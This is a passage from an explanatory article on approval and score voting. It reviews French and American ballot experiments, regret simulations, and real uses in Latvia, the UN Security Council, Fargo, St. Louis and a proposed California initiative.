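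Igersheim and colleagues' further claim that Sanders was the "best" candidate by the voters' true preferences is less certain, because the honest ratings and the ranked ballots give different Condorcet winners. Sanders wins in the honest ratings, where 54 percent preferred him to Clinton, but Clinton wins on the ranked ballots, where 51 percent put her above him. The agreement between scores and honest ratings is also weak evidence that score voting is accurate, because both questions used the same scale. The team acknowledge in an article for ProMarket that this agreement may be unsurprising.

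### Small parties and longer lists

Small-party candidates look much stronger on approval and score ballots. On the four-candidate list, Johnson, a Libertarian, rises from 8.3 percent of votes to 20.7 percent approval, and Stein, a Green, from 3.5 to 11.5 percent. Their average scores are 32 and 26 percent of the maximum. A single-choice ballot doesn't record some of this support, since 74 percent of respondents approved of only one candidate and nearly all of the increase came from the rest.

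But small candidates' scores probably exaggerate how much voters like them. Castle, whom hardly anyone could have known, averaged 0.95 out of 5 on the score ballot and 0.63 in the honest ratings, and Stein averaged 1.21 and 0.78. The wording of the two scales may explain some of the gap. A 0 meant "Worse" on the score ballot and "Do not want this person elected" in the honest ratings, and it is easier to give an unfamiliar candidate a 1 or 2 when the question is only whether they are better or worse.

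The two lists also provide evidence on whether voters adjust their marks to who else is running, which affects whether extra candidates can act as spoilers. Average scores hardly moved when five more candidates were added, but approvals fell. Igersheim and colleagues describe the fall as similar for all four original candidates, at roughly 6 to 10 percentage points each. Proportionally, though, Clinton and Trump lost about a fifth of their approvals, Johnson lost 41 percent and Stein 56 percent. Approval voting therefore reduced vote-splitting without ending it, and the remaining vote-splitting hurt small parties most. The order of the four candidates stayed the same.

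The stable scores are encouraging for score voting, but this was an easy test. Clinton and Trump were on both lists, and most people who liked one disliked the other, so either list gave them a candidate near each end of the scale. A harder test would leave out one of the two.

### Strasbourg in 2022

At the French presidential election of 10 April 2022, 933 of the 1,909 people who voted at two Strasbourg polling stations tried other ballots. Igersheim (2022), in *Voter Autrement 2022, Protocole In Situ Strasbourg*, reports the results. Everyone got an approval ballot. About half also got a score ballot with a scale from −1 to 4, on which a blank counted as −1, and the others graded the candidates in words. After removing incomplete ballots, Igersheim had 864 approval ballots and 443 score ballots:

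| Candidate | Official vote at the two stations | Approvals | Score total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | 41.9% | 63.0% | 853 |
| Jadot | 6.8% | 45.5% | 534 |
| Macron | 25.8% | 37.7% | 411 |
| Poutou | 1.0% | 29.2% | 302 |
| Hidalgo | 1.8% | 25.8% | 298 |
| Roussel | 1.8% | 21.6% | 225 |
| Arthaud | 0.5% | 17.0% | 169 |
| Lassalle | 1.8% | 12.6% | 86 |
| Le Pen | 9.5% | 10.3% | −171 |
| Pécresse | 2.5% | 9.0% | −45 |
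| Zemmour | 5.3% | 7.1% | −267 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 1.4% | 5.1% | −204 |

The first eight candidates finish in the same order on both ballots. Yannick Jadot, the Green, rises from fourth in the official vote to second. Le Pen falls from third to ninth on approvals and tenth on scores. 77 percent of voters gave her a −1 or left her blank. Éric Zemmour, also on the far right, likewise finishes one place lower on scores than on approvals.

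These figures don't show who would have won nationally. Mélenchon took 42 percent of the official vote at these stations, compared with 22 percent nationally, while Le Pen took 9.5 percent, compared with 23 percent nationally. Igersheim did not weight the ballots to correct for this. Jadot and Philippe Poutou, a far-left candidate, also gained partly because the stations' left-wing voters had several left-wing candidates to approve.

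### Does the centre win?

No centrist won in any of these three experiments. Baujard and colleagues note that Bayrou was probably the Condorcet winner in 2012, yet he lost to Hollande under all four experimental rules. They think he would have won under approval voting in 2007, when the official rule kept him out of the second round. Sanders stood to the left of Clinton, and Bloomberg, a more obvious centrist, received only 12 percent approval. In Strasbourg, Emmanuel Macron came third.

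A candidate's breadth of support predicts the results better than their political position does. Of the voters who approved of Clinton, 52 percent also approved of Sanders. Of those who approved of Trump, 13 percent also approved of Sanders and only 5 percent approved of Clinton. As the 100-voter election showed, a centrist has an advantage only if voters on both sides think the centrist is reasonably good.

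The claim about divisive candidates is better supported, but it also has an exception. Igersheim and colleagues class both Clinton and Trump as exclusive because each got many 0s and many 5s, yet Clinton won the four-candidate contest under every method. A divisive candidate can win if the only less divisive rivals are little known or have few supporters.

A single-choice ballot does not always shut out the centre either. Macron led the first round in 2017 with 24 percent and beat Le Pen in the second with 66 percent. *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election* (Baujard and Lebon, 2020) describes how the main parties' primaries chose candidates from the right and left wings, and how Bayrou then stood aside for Macron. Baujard and Lebon also collected 3,853 experimental ballots with approvals at 13 polling stations, and conclude that voters rejected the older parties less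 thoroughly than the official result implied. Under the official rule, a voter who liked the Socialist candidate had little reason to vote for him once polls showed he could not reach the second round.

### Volunteers and campaigns

The French participants were volunteers. Weighting can give each candidate's supporters the right share of the total, but it can't correct for differences between the supporters who took part and those who refused. In 2012, each Le Pen voter in the approval results counted as about three people. If her most committed supporters stayed away, the weighted results would overstate how often her voters approved of other candidates, making the inclusive candidates look stronger than they were.

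More participants would not fix this. *Voter Autrement 2017 for the French Presidential Election* describes data from 6,358 people at polling stations and 37,739 online, but the online participants also chose to take part. The American panel is better in this respect. However, only 61 percent of those invited responded, and Clinton led Trump by 7 points in its four-candidate plurality vote, whereas she won the real popular vote by 2.

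The candidates did not campaign under the tested rules. Samuel Ferey, introducing a 2022 reissue of the 2012 French study, notes that a candidate with 20 percent of the vote may reach the second round of a French presidential election, which makes a divisive campaign worthwhile. Le Pen would have had more reason to court other candidates' supporters under approval voting. Baujard and colleagues add that the parties and their platforms might also be different under those rules, and do not present their results as a forecast.

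Rivals would also campaign differently. Sanders had been out of the race since the summer of 2016, so Republicans had little reason to spend the autumn attacking him. If he had been a serious contender under score voting, he would have faced attacks meant to turn 3s into 0s. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the rules turn a given set of opinions into a result than of who would win after a campaign.

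### Measuring regret

Simulations avoid the problem of volunteers, but only because the researcher invents the voters. The best-known measure is Bayesian regret, the average amount by which voters' total welfare falls short of what the best available candidate would have given them. Smith used it in 1999 and 2000 to compare about 30 voting methods. His procedure is:

1. Give every simulated voter a number, called a utility, for how much they would gain or lose from each candidate's victory. The numbers can be random or come from positions on political issues.
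2. To represent ignorance, add random errors to the utilities on which voters act.
3. Let everyone vote, honestly or tactically, with simulated polls to guide the tactical voters.
4. Count the ballots and find the winner.
5. Add up all voters' true utilities for the winner, and subtract this from the highest total that any candidate could have achieved.
6. Repeat many times and take the average.

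Step 5 can be written as

- regret = max*ₓ* Σ *u*(*x*) − Σ *u*(winner)

where each sum runs over all the voters. In the 100-voter election between L, C and R, if honest scores are utilities, C is worth 700, L 432 and R 418. Plurality voting elects L, with a regret of 268, and instant-runoff voting elects R, with a regret of 282. Approval and score voting elect C and have no regret. Picking a winner at random would give an average regret of 183. Researchers often divide by this random figure, so that 0 means a perfect method and 1 means one no better than a lottery.

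Smith varied the numbers of voters and candidates, the source of the utilities, the mix of honest and tactical voters, and the amount of voter ignorance. In all 720 combinations, score voting had the lowest regret or tied for the lowest within sampling error. He has suggested that switching to score voting could help humanity as much as the invention of democracy did. That comparison assumes undemocratic government is about as good as picking leaders at random, which the simulations don't test.

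The 720 settings are also less independent than they might appear, because methods are compared by total utility in all of them. Someone who thinks a majority favourite should win even when the minority cares more would reject that measure, however many settings used it.

### How utilities become scores

If voters could write their true utilities on the ballot in a shared unit, score voting would always elect the best candidate and, by definition, have zero regret. No such unit exists, and the ballot limits scores to a fixed range, so voters have to convert their utilities into scores. A simulation's results depend heavily on how its simulated voters do this.

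Robert Weber's model of three candidates with uniformly random utilities gives each voting method a percentage equal to one minus its regret, so plurality voting's 75 percent means a regret of 0.25. Each percentage also equals the correlation between the points on a ballot and the voter's utilities, both measured from that voter's own averages.

Suppose voters give their best candidate 1, their worst 0 and the third a score *m* proportional to how far its utility is above the worst candidate's. The squared deviations of the ballot's points from their average add up to 2(1 − *m* + *m*²)/3. Since *m* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this sum averages 5/9. The gap between the best and worst utility averages 1/2, so the products of the points' and utilities' deviations add up to 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18 on average. The utilities' own squared deviations add up to 1/6 on average. The correlation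 between points and utilities is therefore (5/18) ÷ √(5/9 × 1/6) = √(5/6), or 91.3 percent.

| How voters mark the ballot | Weber's measure | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Score: true utilities in a shared unit | 100% | 0 |
| Score: stretched to fit the scale | 91.3% | 0.087 |
| Score or approval: top mark for every candidate above the voter's average | 87.5% | 0.125 |
| Borda count: honest ranking | 86.6% | 0.134 |
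| Plurality: honest favourite | 75% | 0.25 |

Score voting's lead over an honest Borda count is 13.4 percentage points in the first row, 4.7 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Stretching loses information because it gives a voter with little at stake as much influence as one with a lot. With only two candidates, it can lose nearly all the information. In the election that B won by 898 to 510, stretching elects A instead. The regret is 388, twice that of tossing a coin.

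Real voters seem to fall between these rows. In the American survey, about 48 percent of the scores on the nine-candidate list were between 1 and 4, and a purely tactical voter would avoid those scores. But respondents had nothing to gain from tactics in a survey.

### Tactical voters and other models

A simulation also needs a rule for tactical voting under each method. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (2023) explains that using a simple rule for each method, such as voting for the better of the two leading candidates under plurality, makes comparisons depend on largely arbitrary choices. Calculating every voter's best possible ballot is fairer, but difficult with many candidates, and it assumes voters are far more skilful than they are.

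The share of voters who vote tactically is just as uncertain. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* cites one estimate of about 35 percent for British voters and another of 63 to 85 percent for Japanese voters, and finds almost no research outside laboratories on approval, instant-runoff or STAR voting.

Tactical voting can improve results. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) summarises simulations by Lehtinen, who measured how often each method elected the candidate with the highest total utility. Under plurality voting, tactical voting raised the figure from about 35 percent to as much as 95 percent, because voters moved from weak candidates to stronger ones they also liked. It also helped the Borda count, but made very little difference to approval voting. A comparison that assumes honest voters can therefore greatly exaggerate the advantage of approval over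 plurality voting. However, Lehtinen also found that tactical voting caused the Condorcet winner to be elected less often.

Another choice is how to generate the utilities. Rolland and colleagues compared several ways of generating score ballots and found that independent, uniformly random scores, like the utilities in Weber's model, look unrealistic. They recommend spatial models, in which voters and candidates have positions and voters prefer candidates near their own. French data partly support this. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) reports that a single left-to-right order of the candidates could account for the approvals of more than 60 percent of participants in an online experiment. The others approved of combinations that didn't fit that order.

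Changing the spatial model can also change which method looks best. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) compares other methods with minimax, a ranked method that elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. In one test, candidates differed in general attractiveness as well as position, and the "true winner" was the candidate with the highest average rating. Of the methods compared, which included approval, plurality and instant-runoff voting, only the Borda count elected that candidate more often than minimax did. When the candidates differed only in position, minimax beat the Borda count as well. The test did not include score voting, which would have elected the true winner every time if voters had written down their ratings.

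Laboratory results don't always match the simulations either. *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (2020) cites a 2015 experiment by Bassi with New York University students, in which plurality voting was harder to manipulate than approval voting and produced better results for the group. Each election had only five voters and four candidates, so one person's ballot mattered far more than it would in a city election. Still, the students decided for themselves how to use an approval ballot, whereas simulated voters follow a rule their programmer chose.

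## Where have public elections used these ballots, and do voters want them?

No government appears to have elected officials using a score ballot with more than three levels. The evidence on longer scales comes from experiments like those in France, surveys, and elections inside political parties. The Green Party of Utah and branches of the German Pirate Party score their own candidates, and the Independent Party of Oregon switched from approval voting to STAR voting for its nominations in 2020. So nobody can say from experience how candidates for public office would campaign for scores from 0 to 5, or how a recount of a close election would go.

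Two-level (approval) ballots are much older. Between 1294 and 1621, an average of about forty cardinals met to elect each pope. Each could vote for several candidates, and they repeated the vote until one name was on two thirds of the ballots. Venice combined approval votes with drawing lots to choose its doge from the thirteenth century to the eighteenth. Greece, the only one of the three to use the method with a mass electorate, elected its parliament by approval voting from 1864 to 1923, then switched to party-list proportional representation.

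### "For" and "against" in Latvia

Latvians elect their parliament, the Saeima, by choosing one party's list of candidates. They can then mark individual names on that list, and these marks help decide which of the party's candidates get its seats. Under the older rules in the *Saeima Election Law*, a voter could write a plus sign beside a name, leave it unmarked or cross it out. The ballots for the October 2026 election instead had a green "for" box and a red "against" box beside each name.

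According to the encyclopedia entry *2026 Latvian parliamentary election*, a candidate's total is the number of votes for the list, plus the candidate's "for" marks, minus the "against" marks. This is score voting on a 0 to 2 scale among the list's voters, since each gives a candidate 1 point by default, 2 with a "for" and 0 with an "against". If a list gets 1,000 votes, a candidate with 300 "for" marks and 200 "against" has 1,100 points and finishes behind a candidate on the same list with 150 "for" and none "against", who has 1,150.

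Voters often marked candidates "for" or "against". Daily Baltic's *Opposition voters backed candidates most strongly, while coalition voters marked most against* (2026) counts the candidates who got either mark from at least a tenth of their own party's voters. Sovereign Power, an opposition party, had 44 candidates who reached that share with "for" marks. New Unity and the National Alliance, both in the governing coalition, each had ten who reached it with "against" marks. Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs did much better than most of his coalition colleagues, with 70.2 percent of his party's voters in Riga marking him "for".

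The pattern was similar in the previous election, when voters still wrote plus signs and crossed out names, so the new boxes don't seem to have changed how people judged candidates. People who vote for a governing party probably know more about what its politicians have done, so they have more to object to.

Latvia's experience is only a partial guide to single-winner elections, because a Latvian voter can't score candidates from different parties. The marks therefore can't help a compromise candidate win support across party lines, and supporters of one party can't use "against" marks to push down a rival from another.

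### Counting three levels by hand

Latvia's parliament, the Saeima, decided that officials should count the 2026 ballots by hand. The Central Election Commission's *Vadlīnijas par kandidātu balsu skaitīšanas metodēm* (2026) describes in detail two ways to count the candidate marks, though polling stations may use another that suits local conditions.

In the first, a counter takes the ballots with at least one name marked and sorts them into three piles: those for the first candidate, those against, and those that leave the candidate unmarked. The three piles must add up to the number of ballots handed out. The counter then sorts the same ballots again for each remaining candidate in turn. Counters work in pairs and swap ballots without telling each other their results. If their figures differ, they recount until they agree.

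In the second method, one official reads out the numbers of the candidates marked "for" while a colleague keeps a tally, and then they go through the ballots again for "against". A different pair repeats the whole count without seeing the first pair's figures, and the station accepts a result only when two counts match. Under both methods, the station's commission decides how to treat unclear marks.

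With 500 marked ballots and 20 candidates, the first method requires 10,000 decisions about which pile a ballot belongs in, and the second counter has to repeat them all. Even so, BB.LV's *Manual vote counting will delay the election results in the Saeima* (2026) reported in March, six months before the vote, that the commission's chairman, Maris Zviēdris, expected hand counting to delay the results by only one or two hours and to add little to the cost. Daily Baltic's *United List wins Latvia’s election as turnout hits record low* (2026) reported that 806,641 people voted, and news agencies were already publishing figures for individual candidates two days after the election.

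### The search for a UN Secretary-General

The United Nations Security Council also uses a three-level ballot, in informal straw polls to find a candidate it can recommend for Secretary-General. The General Assembly makes the appointment on the Council's recommendation. In the polls, each of the Council's 15 members gets one ballot per candidate, with the options "encouraged", "discouraged" and "no opinion expressed".

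The Council held its first poll of 2026 on 30 July. What's In Blue's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026) explains that members couldn't agree to publish the results, so the Council planned to keep no official record and have its president shred the ballots. The results leaked, as they had in 2016. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the first poll with ten votes in favour. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) reports that she fell to seven in August, when Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana led with eight. Grynspan regained the lead in September with nine.

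By the tenth poll, on 30 November, there were eight candidates. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives leaked figures for four of them. The last two columns below follow from those figures:

| Candidate | Encouraged | Discouraged | Of these, by permanent members | No opinion | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grynspan | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0 | +7 |
| Nusseibeh | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | +3 |
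| Rodrigues Birkett | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | +3 |
| Grossi | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

Grynspan would win easily if the Council added up its ballots as a score election. But a recommendation needs nine votes in favour and no veto from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), and two of those five discouraged her. The Council had not agreed on anyone by 4 December, and Secretary-General António Guterres was due to leave office on the 31st.

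Under this rule, having no opinion hurts a candidate as much as discouraging them when the vote comes from an elected member, because neither counts toward the nine votes needed. For a permanent member the difference matters, because only opposition can block a candidate. In later rounds, the Council prints the permanent members' ballots in red to show whether a candidate faces a possible veto. Members can also change their votes from one poll to the next as they bargain. The polls show that a three-level ballot is useful for sounding out a small group, but they are poor evidence of how it would work in a public election.

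### Fargo's three approval elections

Fargo, the largest city in North Dakota, was the first American city to adopt approval voting. According to the Center for Election Science, six candidates ran for one seat on its city commission in 2015, and the winner received 22 percent of the vote. The city set up a task force on election reform, which considered instant-runoff voting but proposed approval voting. One member, Jed Limke, said in MPR News' *Vote for everyone you like* (2022) that it "felt wrong" for someone to win when four out of five voters had chosen somebody else. In November 2018, 63 percent of Fargo's voters backed the change.

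The city used the method in June of 2020, 2022 and 2024, on the same day as the state primary. The percentages below are shares of ballots, and come from three reports by a results site, approval.vote's *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2020), *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) and *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024):

| Contest | Ballots | Elected | Closest loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, two commissioners | 18,805 | Strand 55.3%, Preston 52.6% | Grindberg 48.9% |
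| 2022, mayor | 15,090 | Mahoney 64.6% | Preston 32.1% |
| 2024, two commissioners | 14,781 | Turnberg 46.3%, Strand 44.5% | Carlson 38.9% |

In 2022 voters also chose two commissioners from a field of 15. The 2024 result shows that approval voting does not guarantee that a majority will approve of the winners, but every winner in these three contests received well over 22 percent.

Press reports often compared the 2024 commission election with the last one under the old rules. For example, an Associated Press story in the Marshall Independent (2025) compared the 18 and 16.5 percent "of the vote" that the 2018 winners received with the 46 and 44.5 percent "of voters" who supported the 2024 winners. These are probably different measures. When voters can choose two commissioners, 18 percent of the votes may come from as many as 36 percent of the voters.

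Fargo's return to the old rules in June 2026 makes a fairer comparison possible. *North Dakota Election Results* lists 37,942 votes for commissioners and 21,627 for mayor. If the same people voted in both contests, the commission winners had the support of about three voters in ten:

| Two winning commissioners | 2024, approval | 2026, at most two marks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all marks | 21.0% and 20.2% | 17.6% and 17.2% |
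| Share of voters | 46.3% and 44.5% | about 31% and 30% |

The winners had broader recorded support under approval voting, but the difference was about 15 percentage points, much less than the 28 points in the press comparison. Some of that 15-point difference is automatic, because every candidate usually gets more marks when voters may mark more than one name.

### North Dakota's ban

State legislators tried twice to end Fargo's system. In January 2023, Representative Ben Koppelman, a Republican from neighbouring West Fargo, introduced a bill to ban approval voting and ranked ballots statewide. Fargo's elected officials strongly opposed it and said their first two approval elections had gone smoothly, according to American Experiment's *Bill standardizing voting process statewide would end Fargo ‘approval voting’ experiment*. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed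 it as state overreach, and legislators failed to override him. The new governor, Kelly Armstrong, signed a similar bill in April 2025.

Koppelman's main argument, which he made to the Associated Press in a story carried by Newsday, was that approval voting elects "vanilla" politicians instead of "principled" ones because more people can tolerate candidates who avoid hard stances. Supporters say much the same about the method but would call these politicians consensus candidates, so the disagreement is partly about what makes a good representative, which can't be settled with election results. Three elections without a comparison group are also not enough to tell whether Fargo's winners were blander than they would have been under the old rules. In the French and American experiments, approval voting tended to help candidates with broad support, who were not always moderates.

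Armstrong and the secretary of state, Michael Howe, argued instead for uniform elections. Armstrong said voters needed a "consistent, efficient and easy-to-understand" experience across the state. This argument has some force, because Fargo's voters had to follow one instruction for city offices and another for the state primary on the same day. But instructions already vary on ballots that ask for one mayor and two commissioners, and Fargo's own officials didn't see a problem after using approval voting. Mayor Tim Mahoney said the system worked for the city.

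According to an Associated Press story in News-Press NOW, some legislators' opposition likely also came from a long-running complaint that Fargo wants to rule itself. Burgum, by contrast, had based his veto on the principle that a city should be able to decide such things locally.

The first election after the ban was on 9 June 2026. Term limits barred Mahoney from running again, and MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026) described five candidates competing to replace him, with voters now limited to one choice. Josh Boschee won with 46.7 percent, ahead of Michelle Turnberg with 27.7 and Denise Kolpack with 15.2. KVRR's *June 9 City of Fargo election results are certified* reports that the county's canvassing board later certified the results.

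Approval voting would probably not have elected Turnberg. She was 4,122 votes behind Boschee, and the other three candidates had only 5,531 supporters combined, so she would have needed approvals from about three quarters of them even if none approved of Boschee. Kolpack is harder to rule out, because many of Boschee's voters may also have liked her.

### St. Louis keeps its approval primary

St. Louis, Missouri, adopted approval voting in November 2020, when more than two thirds of voters passed Proposition D. The measure replaced party primaries for city offices with one nonpartisan primary in March, in which voters can approve any number of candidates. The top two advance to an ordinary election in April. Benjamin Singer, head of the citizens' group Show Me Integrity, has said that support for approval voting in Fargo helped the St. Louis campaign.

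The complaint in St. Louis was also about divided votes. Lyda Krewson had won the 2017 Democratic primary for mayor with 32 percent of the vote, less than two points ahead of Tishaura Jones. The city is heavily Democratic, so the winner of that primary usually becomes mayor.

| Primary | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Tishaura Jones 57% | Cara Spencer 46% | Lewis Reed 39% | Andrew Jones 14% |
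| March 2025 | Cara Spencer 68% | Tishaura Jones 33% | Michael Butler 25% | Andrew Jones 14% |

In both years, the candidate with the most approvals also won in April. Jones beat Spencer by about 52 to 48 percent in 2021, and Spencer beat Jones by about 64 to 36 percent in 2025. So the approvals were a fair guide to which finalist voters preferred, but they can't show whether a single-choice primary would have produced different finalists.

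In November 2024, Missouri voters passed a constitutional amendment that bans ranked ballots. It exempts nonpartisan city elections if the city already had an ordinance on 5 November 2024 requiring a first round from which more than one candidate advances. St. Louis, whose system the amendment might otherwise have threatened, met this condition and held its 2025 primary under the exemption. A Missouri city that adopted the same kind of primary today would not qualify.

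### California's initiative

The largest proposal so far is in California, where all candidates for state and congressional office already compete in one primary and the top two advance. The Approval Voting for Primary Elections Act would let voters mark every candidate they approve of in that primary, but would not change the November election. According to Winger (2026), *California Initiative for Approval Voting*, the act's backers could start collecting signatures in November 2026 and need 546,651 valid ones. They would have 180 days to collect them and hope to put the measure to voters in November 2028.

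The campaign's best example is the June 2026 primary for governor. The two candidates who advanced from a field of 61 had 28 and 24.6 percent of the vote, according to California Approves' *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026). Nearly half the voters had chosen someone who was eliminated, and nobody knows which of the finalists, if either, they would also have accepted.

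Some of the campaign's other arguments are weaker. It claims that a candidate with 51 percent support and 49 percent opposition would no longer be safe from a rival with 55 or 60 percent approval. That would be true if the primary chose the winner. But both candidates would normally advance to November, when voters can choose only one, and the first would still win if the 51 percent preferred that candidate. The campaign also contrasts the 32 percent in St. Louis before the reform, when voters could choose only one candidate, with the 57 and 68 percent afterwards, when they could choose more than one.

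Approval voting would also change which parties reach the final. Take 100 voters, 60 of whom support one party and 40 another:

- If the larger party has six candidates with 10 votes each and the smaller has two with 20 each, a single-choice primary sends both of the smaller party's candidates to November. Approval voting can prevent this, because the 60 can support several of their own party's candidates.
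- If the larger party has two candidates and the smaller has one, a single-choice primary sends the smaller party's candidate through with 40 votes. Under approval voting, the larger party can take both places with 60 approvals each.

The second outcome may look unfair to the smaller party's supporters, but they could still decide which of the two finalists wins. In the primary, they could also approve the one they disliked less.

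California Approves argues that counties would need no new machines, software or ballot design, that there would be "no added administrative cost", and that results would arrive as quickly as they do now. The claim about equipment is plausible, since counting approvals is the same addition that officials already do. The claim about cost is harder to believe, because officials would have to rewrite their instructions, test the machines with ballots that have several marks, and tell millions of people about the change. These expenses would be small compared with the cost of running a statewide election.

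### Other proposals

Approval voting has not done well when voters have had a choice between reforms. In November 2022, Seattle asked its voters whether to change the city's primaries and, if so, whether to use approval voting or ranked ballots. About three quarters of those who answered the second question chose ranked ballots. Voters in Lane County, Oregon, narrowly rejected STAR voting in 2018. In May 2024, roughly two thirds of voters in Eugene, the county's largest city, voted against it.

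Most local reform campaigns in the United States now favour ranked ballots. Irvine in California, Honolulu in Hawaii and Longmont in Colorado put proposals to adopt them to voters in November 2026. Griffiths (2026), in *More Cities Are About to Put Ranked Choice Voting to the Test*, counts seven cities in California and five in Colorado that had already adopted ranked ballots. No American city has adopted a score ballot.

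### Choosing to vote as usual

Referendum results depend on campaigns, spending and wording, so they are a rough guide to which ballot people prefer. André Blais, Carolina Plescia and Semra Sevi studied these preferences more directly in *Choosing to "Vote As Usual"*, which they summarised in a brief for the Electoral Reform Research Group.

Researchers ran two surveys around the Super Tuesday primaries of 2020. The first was open to people in Super Tuesday states who could vote in the Democratic primary, and it listed six real candidates, including Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. The second was nationally representative and used invented candidates, listing each one's age and main policy priority. In both surveys, respondents voted on the same list of candidates four times, using a single-choice ballot, an approval ballot, a ranked ballot and a 0 to 5 score ballot in random order. They rated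 their satisfaction with each ballot from 0 to 10 straight after using it, and at the end they chose their favorite.

| | Single-choice | Approval, ranked and score |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, real candidates | 3.36 | 2.22 (average of the three) |
| Average rating, invented candidates | 3.08 | 2.31 (average of the three) |
| Chosen as best, both surveys | more than 60% | less than 20% each |

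The ratings in the table are scaled so that each person's four ratings add up to 10. Ratings of 8, 8, 4 and 0, for example, become 4, 4, 2 and 0. This removes differences between generous and strict raters, but it also gives more weight to people who disliked nearly everything. If one respondent gave the single-choice ballot a 2 and the others 0, that 2 becomes a 10, while if another gave it a 10 and each of the others an 8, the 10 becomes about 2.9 and each 8 about 2.4.

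The final question makes the single-choice ballot look more popular than it was. In each survey, nearly half the respondents gave their highest rating to at least two ballots, usually including the single-choice ballot. When they had to name one favourite, most of these people chose the single-choice ballot, which they already knew. Blais and colleagues conclude that Americans have no strong demand for a new ballot and no very strong resistance to one.

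The researchers attribute the result to familiarity. Education made no difference to how much people liked the single-choice ballot, though less educated people should have liked it more than others did if its appeal were that it is easy. Age mattered most, with older people much more attached to the single-choice ballot. Republicans also strongly preferred it, and disliked ranked ballots in particular. People who had already used ranked ballots rated them higher than others did.

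The case for familiarity is reasonable but incomplete. Education is only a rough measure of how hard someone finds a ballot, and highly educated people may also prefer the quickest option. People who have used ranked ballots mostly live in places that chose to adopt them, so they may have liked the idea beforehand. Respondents were also judging ballots in an imaginary election, so they had little reason to care about vote-splitting or spoilers, the main reasons reformers give for changing the ballot. Blais and colleagues accept that arguments about candidates and campaigns might still persuade people.

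### People who had tried the ballots

In the French experiment of 2007, most people who answered the questionnaire thought score voting could be used in official elections. This seems to conflict with the American surveys, but the French respondents had volunteered to try something new, while the American surveys included many people who would not have volunteered. The French question was also easier to agree with, because a voter can think score voting could work in official elections and still prefer the existing ballot.

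Neither group had used a new method in real elections, as people in Fargo and St. Louis have. Voters in those two cities adopted approval voting by large margins before they had tried it. Fargo's residents never got to vote on whether to keep it, because the state banned it.

Private organisations have also used approval voting. The Mathematical Association of America adopted it in 1986, and several other academic and professional societies did so over the next few years. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers dropped it in 2002. Dartmouth College alumni, who had used it to nominate trustees, rejected it most clearly, voting by 82 to 18 percent in 2009 to replace it with a conventional runoff.
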